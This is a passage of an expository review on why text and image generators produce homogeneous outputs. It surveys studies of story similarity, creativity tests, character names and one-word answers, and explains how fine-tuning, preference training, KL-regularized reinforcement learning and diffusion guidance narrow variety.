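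Rating the similarity of two stories on a scale is hard, so D K and Hatzel instead had judges read a reference story and two candidates, then pick the candidate whose narrative was closer to the reference. Two people judged each of 100 triplets and agreed on 86% of them. When the reference came from one model and the candidates from a different model and a person, the judges chose the model's story 91.1% of the time. When a person wrote the reference, they still chose the model's story over the other person's in 72.7% of judgments, although this figure comes from only 11 triplets.

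For the full set of 53,240 triplets, GPT-5 broke each story down into themes, actions and outcomes, and the candidate with the more similar embedding counted as the closer match. This method agreed with the human judges 82% of the time, close to the rate at which the judges agreed with each other. For almost all the models outside a small, partly trained family, a model's second story was the closer match in 80% to 90% of cases. The second human story was the closer match only 30.8% of the time. That figure would be 50% if human stories resembled each other as much as they resembled the models' stories.

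That last number is the closest thing in this literature to evidence that generated stories are average in the sense of being central. If stories were points on a line, with people's scattered in a bell curve and a model's at the middle, a person's point would be closer to the middle than to another person's point about 65% of the time. The percentage rises with more dimensions. So a model that wrote the middling version of every story would tend to be closer to a person's story than a second person's story is, as the models here were.

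Smaller models don't fit this pattern. D K and Hatzel ran separate comparisons within groups of models, with GPT-5 as the judge, and kept only its most confident answers. GPT-5 picked the second human story over the model's as closer to the first in 6.8% of comparisons with large commercial models, 21.6% with mid-sized open models, and 50% with three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. The smallest models' stories were still much alike, but they were no closer to people's stories than people's stories were to each other. D K and Hatzel take this as a sign that models converge on a generic "mean" narrative as they grow. That is plausible, but the groups also differ in their makers and training.

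In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) studied much longer texts, starting from published fiction. They took 10,272 short stories from anthologies and used a language model to infer a writing prompt from each. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote stories from those prompts. Stories in the whole collection averaged about 4,750 words. The researchers also used one of the five models, Gemini 3 Flash, to answer 304 questions about every story, such as how often it jumps in time.

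The generated stories were tidier. Narrators explained the theme in 77% of the generated stories and 52% of the human ones, and 79% of the generated stories had no subplots, compared with 57% of the human ones. Russell and colleagues then treated the answers as coordinates and measured how far stories lie from the centre of their own group. The average distance was 33.2 for human stories and 27.4 for a model's, so people's stories were about a fifth more spread out. By this measure, the models' stories are less varied than people's, but the difference is much smaller than the time metaphor suggests.

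Russell and colleagues also scored each story's rarity by its distance from its 25 nearest neighbours. Human stories were on average at the 71st percentile of rarity and generated ones at the 49th. Among the six stories for each prompt, the human one was the rarest 57.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Part of this difference follows from the design, because five of every six stories came from models. If the models' stories resemble each other, each has many close neighbours, while the human stories are fewer and lie elsewhere. A collection with five human stories for every generated one could make the generated stories look rare.

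The shared prompt is another complication. In *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, Sedaghat Payam (2026) tried to measure its effect on the same stories, using 213 of the narrative features. The distance between two models' stories was about 41% smaller when the models had the same prompt than when they had different but similar prompts. Leaving out the features that each prompt most directly concerned, about two per prompt, hardly changed the result.

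The models converge more than a similar topic would explain. But people writing from the same detailed prompt would converge too, and the collection has only one human story for each prompt. The author of that story didn't work from the prompt, which was written afterward as a summary of the story.

### Creativity tests

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave 22 models and 102 people three standard creativity tests that ask for lists of words or short phrases. They chose these tests over stories because lists leave less room for style, and they worried that models' shared habits of phrasing would make stories look alike even when the ideas differed.

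In the Alternative Uses Test, people list unusual uses for an ordinary object, such as a fork or a pair of pants. In the Divergent Association Task, they list ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. In Forward Flow, they start from a word and give the next word that comes to mind, then the next, up to twenty. Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same* includes the sample chain fire, candle, wax, hair, comb, honey, bee.

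For each test, Wenger and Kenett joined each participant's answers into one string, embedded it, and compared it with every other participant's string. They did the same for the models. Because the people and the models answered the same questions and were measured the same way, shared prompts can't explain a difference between the two groups. For the statistical tests, they kept only one model from each of seven developers, because five versions of Llama would probably give similar answers just because they come from the same developer.

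Individually, the models matched or beat people on originality, but their answers were much more similar to each other than people's were. The journal version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), reports the same result. Both findings can hold because one model can list ten unrelated words and a second model can list the same ten. A test that scores one participant at a time does not measure this similarity, so a chatbot can do well on a creativity test and still give similar answers to a whole class of students who use it.

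### Names and single words

Some choices in a text, such as characters' names, can be compared without embeddings. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models and calculated the chance that two characters have the same name. This is the same coincidence measure that gave 0.46 for the toy metaphors.

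With no special instructions, the chance that two of a model's characters shared a name averaged 7.3%, the same as if the model had picked evenly from about 14 names. A model's most common name typically went to more than a fifth of its characters. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the most common names in every language tested, but models also differed. Google's Gemma 3, for example, often used Tiber, though mostly in English. Someone who read stories from several models would therefore see a wider range of names than someone who read stories from one.

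Mozo Quesada and colleagues had no human fiction for comparison, so they used birth registers. Leo was the most common name in both the French stories and the French register, but 16.6% of the characters had it, compared with 0.7% of the babies. No name in the register has a share above 0.7%, so the chance that two babies share a name is at most 0.7%, which means the effective number of names is at least 140. The comparison is rough because novelists don't choose names the way parents do, but naming every sixth character Leo would still be unusual for a novelist.

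Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and asked for one-word answers. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer made up 95% for tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. When Parikh asked the models to pick a word without specifying a category, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

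People have favourites as well. For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with psychological norms, which record the examples American undergraduates wrote down when given a category. The most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers, and the models were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Only 31% of students named oak as their first tree. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of students, but it came up only 3 times in 828 answers from models.

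Word frequency in ordinary text doesn't explain these favourites. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of the models' 828 vegetable answers. In only 14 of the 96 categories, the models' top answer was also the word most common in ordinary text among all the answers they gave. Word frequency is an imperfect guide to what people would say when asked for a vegetable, so the models could still be reproducing human answers accurately. The comparison with the students is more direct evidence against that, although the students were a narrow group and answered around 2004.

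The census also shows that a model's answers can be unusual without being varied. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight attempts, while most models say cheddar and apple. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, differed from the rest by giving scattered answers, 32% of which came from no other model.

### A thousand people or one author

All these comparisons depend on whether a model counts as one author or as many. A thousand answers from one model can be compared with answers from a thousand people or with a thousand attempts by one author, and the choice can reverse the conclusion about which texts are more alike.

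Suppose that each person in the toy population never changes their comparison for time. Sixty people in a hundred compare it to a river, thirty to a thief and ten to a glacier. Two people chosen at random match with probability 0.46, so the population has an effective number of 2.2, while any one person, asked repeatedly, has an effective number of 1. A model that always says "river" is as varied as each person but has less than half the population's variety. A model that draws rivers, thieves and glaciers in the population's proportions is as varied as the population, and more varied than any person in it.

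Real people are less rigid than that, but authors do have favourite plots and turns of phrase. The studies with human baselines settle the question of units in different ways:

| Study | What a model contributes | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|
| D K and Hatzel | Two stories per prompt | Two stories per prompt, by different authors |
| Russell and colleagues | One story for each of 10,272 prompts | The published stories behind those prompts |
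| Wenger and Kenett | One set of answers per test item | One set per person, from 102 people |
| Parikh | Eight answers, or one vote | One first answer per person |

In D K and Hatzel's study, a model's similarity to itself comes from two attempts by the same system, while the human figure comes from two strangers. Setting 80% to 90% beside 30.8% therefore mixes the two units. The fairer number is the one for two different models, whose stories the human judges found closer to each other than to a person's story 91.1% of the time. That gap is still large. Russell and colleagues compare one model with a whole shelf of anthologies, so it is almost surprising that the human stories were only a fifth more spread out. (The prompts did some of the work, since each one carried over part of a published story's premise.)

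Parikh also counted each model once, by its most frequent answer, and compared the resulting 105 votes with the students' first answers in the 14 categories with enough human data. The top answer received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the people. So different models also tend to give the same answers, and a person who asks three different chatbots gets much less than three independent opinions. Many of the models are closely related, however, so their 105 votes are not independent. Wenger and Kenett's sample of seven developers is less affected by this problem, but it is very small.

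*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) describes a study by Moon and colleagues that measured how much new variety each extra essay adds to a collection. That amount shrinks as any collection grows, but it shrank faster for essays written by models than for essays written by people. This is consistent with a model's essays looking as varied as one person's in a set of five, but much less varied than a crowd's in a set of five hundred.

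No single person wrote fifty metaphors in these studies, so they provide no data for comparing a model with one author. That comparison would matter to someone who wants to know whether a chatbot is a duller writer than a particular novelist. Most critics worry about the culture as a whole, so the relevant comparison is with a population of writers. If a thousand users send the same request to one model, they get a thousand draws from one distribution, whereas a thousand people writing for themselves would each draw from their own.

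Nearly all the experiments hold the prompt fixed, because otherwise nobody could separate the model's variety from the users'. This makes them a good test of the model, but they underestimate how varied its users' published texts will be, because users rarely send identical requests.

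## Which stage of training makes the texts alike?

Comparing finished chatbots with people can show that variety is missing, but not which stage of training removed it. Most companies release only the final model. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes the intermediate versions of its Olmo models and their training data, so researchers can give the same prompts to the base model, the fine-tuned model and the finished assistant.

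### Three lines from one base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all descended from one base model. They fall into three lines:

- **Think** writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million example answers, all written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Preference training and reinforcement learning followed.
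- **Instruct** answers directly. It starts from the fine-tuned Think model and has a second round of fine-tuning on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. The later stages are similar to Think's.
- **RL-Zero** skips the example answers and the preference training, and applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model.

The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming and stories, and calculated the average embedding distance between the answers (one minus their similarity). The table shows the average change in variety at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

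| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct go through the same kinds of training but lose their variety at different points, so the method alone doesn't determine when that happens. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep first drop to its two teachers. This makes sense because fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, which rewards a model for matching its examples. If two similar models wrote all the examples, a model that matched them perfectly would be about as varied as those two. Instruct's broader second round restored a median of 40% of the variety lost in the first.

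The two lines differ in more than the number of teachers, though, and they ended up with almost equally little variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affect when and how sharply variety falls, but probably not how much.

RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety but is a much weaker assistant. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

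### What happened to the stories

Across 500 story prompts, the effective number of different stories among 16 attempts at each prompt fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for both finished assistants. This number is calculated from embeddings, so it isn't comparable with the 2.2 for the toy metaphors. Most of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning, which removed 56% of the base model's embedding distance in the Think line and 49% in the Instruct line. The later stages together removed between 7% and 14% more.

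The wording became more varied at the same time, with a measure of distinct words and phrases rising from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think. A reader who checked only for repeated sentences would therefore conclude that training had helped. Turning off Think's written reasoning hardly restored the variety of its stories, which suggests that the narrowing is in the trained model and not in the format of its answers.

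The finished assistants, Think and Instruct, also wrote better stories than the base model, according to GPT-4.1-mini, which preferred each assistant's stories in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept about 100% of the base model's variety on story prompts and won only about half of its comparisons, which is unsurprising, since none of its rewards concerned stories.

Some of the lost variety probably came from removing failed answers. Karouzos and colleagues tested this on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring variety among the correct answers alone. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was a narrowing of the correct answers. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% remained, so the loss came mostly from removing wrong programs. Stories have no correct answers, so the same test isn't possible, and a language model's judgment is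 a rough substitute.

### Measured against human stories

Even if the base model's stories got a perfect score, the base model would be the wrong standard for comparison. The complaint is that generated work varies less than people's work, and a base model's work may vary more than people's.

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore compared each stage with human writing. They cut more than 3,300 published or workshop stories at four points, between 40% and 90% of the way through, and had four versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model finish them, using the original endings as the human baseline. For stories from *The New Yorker*, they measured how much the writing style varied from story to story and how unevenly each ending moved between topics. A human writer may, for example, stay on one subject for several sentences and then jump to another.

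| Version | Variance of style across stories (human = 1) | Unevenness of topic shifts, compared with human |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.03 | −8.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.84 | −15.1% |
| After preference training | 0.49 | −22.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.52 | −22.2% |

The base model's style varied six times as much as that of the human writers. Fine-tuning removed 86% of that variance, leaving it only 16% below the human level, and preference training then reduced it to about half the human level. On this measure, preference training made the stories much more uniform than people's, even though fine-tuning removed more variance. The topic shifts, by contrast, were already a little too even in the base model, and each of the next two stages made them more so.

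Training also moved the emotional content past the human level. About 20% of the sentences in the human endings expressed conflict, compared with 47% for the base model and 7.5% for the final one. Neutral sentences made up about 29% of the human endings, compared with 13% for the base model and 45% for the final one.

Li and colleagues ran the same test on 230 stories from writing workshops and 100 from a self-publishing website. Conflict or surprise appeared in about 41% of the sentences in the human-written *New Yorker* endings, 26% in the workshop ones and 23% in the website ones. When the final model wrote the endings, the share fell by about 21 points for the *New Yorker* stories and by 6 or 7 for the others, which left the three groups within 3.3 points of each other. The model ended literary and amateur stories in much the same way, and the result was closer to the amateur fiction.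 This is probably the closest thing to a measurement of what critics call "average", but it concerns features of the text and not its quality, and Li and colleagues had no readers rate the endings.

The difference between the base model and the fine-tuned one is also hard to interpret, because the researchers gave the base model only the unfinished text but also instructed the other versions to continue it. Comparisons of base and finished models from Qwen, Llama and Gemma found the same loss of conflict and surprise, but they can't show at which stage of training it happened.

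Results from earlier Olmo models also don't point to one stage. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the narrowing of a model's possible continuations as it writes a story. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2, they narrowed by 42.3% at fine-tuning and 20.5% at preference training, while in the 13-billion-parameter version they narrowed by 14.9% and 25.6%. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) used a separate base model to measure how predictable stories were. Stories from Zephyr, another open model, were 24.9% less surprising per token after fine-tuning and stayed about the same after preference training.

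### The mathematics of preference training

Fine-tuning teaches a model to copy examples, so its outputs can only be as varied as those examples. Preference training and reinforcement learning instead raise the probability of answers that score well.

Developers usually start with pairs of answers and a rater's choice from each pair. They assume that each answer has a reward, and that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B))). This probability is 50% if the rewards are equal and 73% if A's reward is higher by 1.

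Training then looks for the distribution *p* that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(*p* ‖ *p*₀),

where *p*₀ is the distribution of the model at the start of the stage. The KL divergence here measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and β sets the price of moving. Without this penalty, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well.

The best distribution has an exact formula:

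*p*\*(answer) ∝ *p*₀(answer) × exp(*r*(answer) / β).

In the optimal distribution *p*\*, each answer's probability is its old probability times a factor that grows with its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Writing out the divergence in the objective and collecting terms gives a constant minus β × KL(*p* ‖ *p*\*). That divergence is smallest when *p* = *p*\*, so *p*\* maximizes the objective. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method used for Olmo, skips the separate reward model but has the same optimum.

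The formula doesn't mention variety. Whether the optimum is narrower than the starting model depends on the rewards and on β.

### Raters who like the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the rewards themselves favour typical text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge statements as truer when they are easy to process. If raters have the same tendency, they will prefer conventional answers to equally good alternatives, which Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias.

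They model it by adding a term to the reward:

*r* = *r*(true) + α × ln *p*₀,

where *r*(true) is the answer's real merit, *p*₀ is its probability under the base model, which stands in for how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias. (Their version also has a noise term, which cancels out.) Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

*p*\* ∝ *p*₀ × exp(*r*(true)/β) × exp((α/β) × ln *p*₀).

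The last factor is just *p*₀ raised to the power α/β, so

*p*\* ∝ *p*₀^(1 + α/β) × exp(*r*(true)/β).

When several answers have equal merit, as metaphors for time might, the merit factor is the same for all of them and cancels, leaving the base model's distribution raised to a power greater than 1. When α is twice β, the power is 3. Cubing 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001, and dividing by their total of 0.244 gives the last row of the table.

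| α/β | Power | River | Thief | Glacier | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.885 | 0.111 | 0.004 | 1.3 |

The effect is the same as lowering the temperature to one third, except that it applies to whole answers and is built into the model. A slight preference for the familiar can therefore make a common answer nearly the only one, even if no rater thought the glacier was bad.

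To check that raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer that had a higher probability per token under a base model tended to be rated more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. When the difference in probability was one standard deviation larger, the odds of a higher helpfulness rating were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave smaller estimates of α, 0.46 and 0.49.

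An appendix to *Verbalized Sampling* reports that five base models assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer in 52% to 62% of pairs across four preference datasets. But one of these datasets contains GPT-4's choices, so it provides little evidence about human taste.

This is decent evidence that raters tend to prefer probable text, but it doesn't establish that they prefer it because it is familiar. Some correct answers are muddled or badly organized, and a base model will probably assign them lower probability than equally correct but clearer ones. The ratings also concern helpful answers to ordinary requests, and a reader may want something else from a poem.

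The estimates can't be put straight into the formula either, because the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, whereas the estimates use the average per token. For answers of 200 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token is equivalent to about 0.003 for the whole text. The power would then be only 1.03 with β at 0.1, but about 3.9 with β at 0.001. The preference data support the direction of the effect, but its size depends heavily on β, which is a training setting.

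### When small differences in reward become large

Even raters with no bias toward the familiar could produce a narrow model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the same formula to show this. Dividing the optimum for one answer by the optimum for another gives

*p*\*(a) / *p*\*(b) = (*p*₀(a) / *p*₀(b)) × exp((*r*a − *r*b) / β).

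Differences in reward therefore become exponential differences in probability. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.1 higher. With β at 0.1, the better answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other, and with β at 0.01, about 22,000 times as likely. The researchers' project page, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), mentions 0.001 as a setting that leaves effectively one solution.

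The surviving answer needn't be typical. If raters prefer the glacier to the river and the thief by 0.1, and β is 0.01, the model will answer with a glacier more than 99.9% of the time. This might explain oddities such as the model in Parikh's census that named gouda as its cheese every time. The mechanism explains why a model's answers are alike, but it takes something like typicality bias to explain why they are also conventional.

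Equal rewards don't narrow the choice among good answers, but they can't widen it either. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, every correct answer typically earns the same reward, so the exponential factor for any two of them is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. A river that was six times as likely as a glacier stays six times as likely, whatever the value of β.

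GX-Chen and colleagues correct this by changing the rewards. They choose as an anchor a good answer that the starting model already finds likely, then give every other good answer a bonus of β × ln(*p*₀(anchor) / *p*₀(answer)). With the river as the anchor and β at 0.1, the thief's bonus is 0.07 and the glacier's is 0.18. The optimal model then gives each of the three answers a probability of one third. In tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules, the change increased variety without reducing quality.

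The correction needs a reliable way to tell which answers are good, and that is easier to judge for molecules than for metaphors. It also aims to make answers equally probable rather than match how often people give them. In the toy case, the effective number would rise from 2.2 to 3, and the model would compare time to a glacier more often than people do. That would probably suit a magazine editor, but not a researcher simulating a population, who needs the human frequencies.

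*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximizing the average reward causes collapse, and that the KL penalty only holds it back. If a river earns 1.00 and a thief 0.99, always choosing the river gives the highest average. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards, so the river and the thief would be nearly equally likely. The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, since a tiny β means almost no penalty.

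Both describe the end point of training, and real training usually stops well short of it. The RL-Zero versions of Olmo kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, even though Olmo's reinforcement learning has no KL penalty, which should make it especially prone to collapse. The type of reward may have mattered, too. One version rewarded for programs that run correctly kept 88%, and one rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99%. But a second programming version, trained longer, kept more variety than the first on most tasks.

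### Was the sameness there all along?

In all these explanations, the base model starts out varied and later training narrows it. Fortier and colleagues argue instead that the convergence is latent in the base model, and that post-training reveals and amplifies it.

They first repeated the Artificial Hivemind test on versions of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, two open model families, from successive stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo's answers already had an average similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for the final model. At every stage, nearly the same requests produced the most uniform answers.

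This could mean that fine-tuning created the sameness or that it exposed it. To find out which, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 that showed how to write a metaphor. None of the 30 concerned the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images the researchers expected for them. The fine-tuned model still often used the same images, comparing time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph and doubt to a shadow. On average, the most common image for each topic made up 39% of the answers.

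They then added one more example per topic. When the example used the model's most common image, that image's average share rose to 69%. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in at most 12% of the answers. When it used an implausible image, such as time as a sandwich, that image did not become common, and 48% of the metaphors for time were still rivers.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a convergence but not introduce one. Their follow-up weakens this conclusion, because five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor, less than 1% of the training set, were enough for the model to learn it. Commercial fine-tuning sets contain millions of examples, so a recurring image could easily appear in them thousands of times.

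The more persuasive evidence comes from base models with no fine-tuning. When given the start of a plain sentence introducing a metaphor about time, they completed it with varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. Adding "Sure! Happy to help." before the same sentence reproduced much of the effect of post-training. Llama then compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, and Olmo compared it to a thief in 85%.

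This result makes sense for a model that has learned to imitate many kinds of writer. Its metaphors can be varied across all the contexts in which people write them, but narrow in range when it writes as a helpful assistant. Post-training then makes the assistant context the default. Examples of metaphors in the prompt had a similar effect. Llama used the river metaphor 82% of the time after three well-known examples and 27% of the time after three less conventional ones.

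So the accounts conflict less than they appear to. Raising probabilities to a power keeps them in the same order, so typicality bias can only strengthen favourites that the starting model already has. Fortier and colleagues observed the same strengthening of existing favourites in fine-tuning. No raters were involved at that stage, so typicality bias can't directly explain a loss of variety there, but the example answers usually come from finished assistants, which may pass on the effects of their own preference training.

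Fortier and colleagues doubt that more varied fine-tuning data would solve the problem, while Karouzos and colleagues recommend examples from more teachers. The Instruct line's partial recovery supports the second view, as do the survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, although survey answers are far simpler than stories. The latent account also does not easily explain why the favourites change. Olmo's base model compared time to a thief when prompted to sound helpful, but the sample answers from its later versions all compare time to a river.

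### Elias in the lighthouse

Researchers can look for the source of one recurring story in the training data. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models made by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute, using minimal prompts such as "Write a story." At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" was in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name Elias in 26.5%. More than half of Claude's stories had the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

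They then searched for these words in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels and in Olmo 3's training data. The table gives the number of appearances per million words.

| Word | Generated stories | Novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

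The names are much more common in the post-training stories than in anything Olmo saw earlier, so the habit could plausibly have begun there. But imitation can't explain its extent. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories, or 3.9%, contain any of the 11 words, even though the list includes ordinary ones such as "baker" and "mayor". The proportion rises from 3.0% of the stories in the fine-tuning data to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data, still far below 88.3%.

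Raising the probabilities to a power greater than 1 could close the gap. Suppose that 3% of a model's stories are about lighthouses and the remaining 97% are divided equally among 970 other kinds. Lighthouse stories aren't typical of this collection, but they are 30 times as common as any other kind. Squaring the probabilities raises their share to 48%, and cubing them raises it to 97%. The example is artificial, since real stories don't come in equal-sized kinds, but it shows how preference training could turn a rare theme into a default even if no rater asked for it.

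Hamilton and Mimno suggest another reason, which they present as speculation. Much of the fiction in the post-training data is fan fiction about copyrighted characters or contains adult material. If later training steers models away from both, a quiet story about an old man and a lamp may be among the safest options left.

No one has tested either explanation directly. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair, so their figures don't show whether lighthouses were equally common in the rejected answers. If they were, the pairs didn't favour lighthouses, and the model's tendency to write about them must have another source. Retraining Olmo without the 3,053 stories would show whether its use of the name Elias depends on them.

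## Are generated images more uniform than human ones?

The complaint that generative AI produces averages could be literally true of images, though not of text, because words have no mean. A digital picture is a grid of brightness values, so averaging a thousand portraits gives a blurry face. The most common kind of image generator also calculates an average at every step of making a picture.

### From noise to one picture

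Stable Diffusion and many of its rivals are diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise. To train one, developers mix random noise into pictures and adjust the network until it estimates that noise well. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, write each mixture as *z* = α*x* + σε, where *x* is the clean picture, ε is the noise, and α and σ set the proportions. An estimate of the noise also gives an estimate of the clean picture, because subtracting the noise from the mixture leaves the picture.

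The model is trained to minimize squared error, and the mean is the guess that does this. Its best estimate for a noisy picture is therefore the mean of all the clean pictures that could lie under the noise, weighted by how likely each one is. When the noise is heavy, almost any picture could lie under it, so the estimate is a blur.

The software starts from pure noise, and the network's first estimate is a blurry mean of all the clean pictures possible at that point. Critics would be right that the output is average if the software stopped there. But it moves only a small part of the way toward that estimate, then has the network estimate again. With slightly less noise, fewer clean pictures are possible, so the next mean is sharper. After about fifty steps, the pictures being averaged are practically identical.

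The smallest example is a picture with one pixel. Suppose half the training pictures are black (−1) and half are white (+1), so their mean is grey (0). The table shows one run that starts from a noise value of 0.5.

| Weight of the clean picture in the mixture (α) | Best estimate of the clean pixel |
|---|---|
| 0 (pure noise) | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 |

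The first estimate is exactly the grey average, and the last is white. A start of −0.5 leads to black through the mirror image of these steps. Half of all random starts are positive, so half the finished pictures are white, as in the training set, and none are grey. Averaging pictures would give the same grey every time. (Some samplers also add a little fresh noise at each step, so the starting point doesn't settle everything.)

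The same holds for real pictures. Ho and Salimans note that with a correct model and enough steps, the generated pictures follow the distribution of the originals. Any loss of variety must come from an imperfect model or from something developers add.

### Turning up the caption

One such addition is guidance, which helps pictures match the user's request more clearly. Developers can make a language model's output more predictable by lowering the temperature, but the obvious equivalent for a diffusion model, reducing the noise during generation, produces blurry pictures. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), Dhariwal and Nichol instead used a separate image classifier to push each step toward the requested category. Stronger pushes made the pictures more convincing but less varied.

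Ho and Salimans got the same effect without the classifier. During training they randomly left out the label on some pictures, so one network learned to estimate the noise both with and without it. At each step of generation, they combine the two estimates:

guided estimate = (1 + *w*) × (estimate with the caption) − *w* × (estimate without it).

The difference between the two estimates is the caption's influence, which the guidance weight *w* amplifies. Without guidance (*w* = 0), the caption has its normal influence, and at *w* = 1 it has twice that. Guidance roughly multiplies the probability of each picture by the chance that such a picture would have that caption, raised to the power *w*.

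Suppose that 60% of the photographs captioned "teacher" are plain portraits, 30% show someone at a blackboard, and 10% show someone in a playground. Most portraits have other captions, so the caption "teacher" might appear on 10% of portraits, 50% of blackboard scenes and 20% of playground scenes.

| Guidance weight *w* | Portrait | Blackboard | Playground | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
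| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.988 | 0.008 | 1.02 |

Guidance steers a model toward the picture that most unmistakably fits the caption rather than the most common one, so it works more like caricature than averaging. This may partly explain Steyerl's observation that generated bodies converge on extremes.

To measure the trade-off, Ho and Salimans generated 50,000 small pictures at each setting. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of the generated set with those of real photographs, and a lower score is better. The Inception score rises when a classifier confidently recognises what each picture shows.

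| Guidance weight *w* | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 53.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 170.1 |
| 4 | 26.2 | 260.2 |

A little guidance brings the set of generated images closer to real photographs, presumably because it removes failures. With more guidance, each image becomes easier to recognise, but the set becomes less like real photographs. FID, which measures this difference, combines quality and variety, so it can't show how much of the change is lost variety. But Ho and Salimans also report that samples visibly become more alike, with saturated colours. They warn that the loss of variety could do harm where some kinds of picture are already rare in the data.

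The technique is also used outside diffusion models. *Computational Tradeoffs in Image Synthesis* (2024) applies the same formula, with weights of 5 and 8, to models that generate an image token by token.

### Training on preference scores

Developers can also train image generators on scores that approximate human taste, usually produced by another network that has learned from people's choices between pictures. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, an open model from Black Forest Labs, against one such scorer using several published methods. They then measured how much the images varied in style, faces and tone.

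| Version | Preference score | Coverage of styles (higher = more varied) | Similarity of faces (lower = more varied) | Variation in tone (higher = more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.310 | 0.179 | 0.280 | 0.408 |
| Trained with DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.130 | 0.348 | 0.259 |
| Trained with Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.044 | 0.391 | 0.168 |
| Trained with SRPO | 0.296 | 0.234 | 0.259 | 0.352 |
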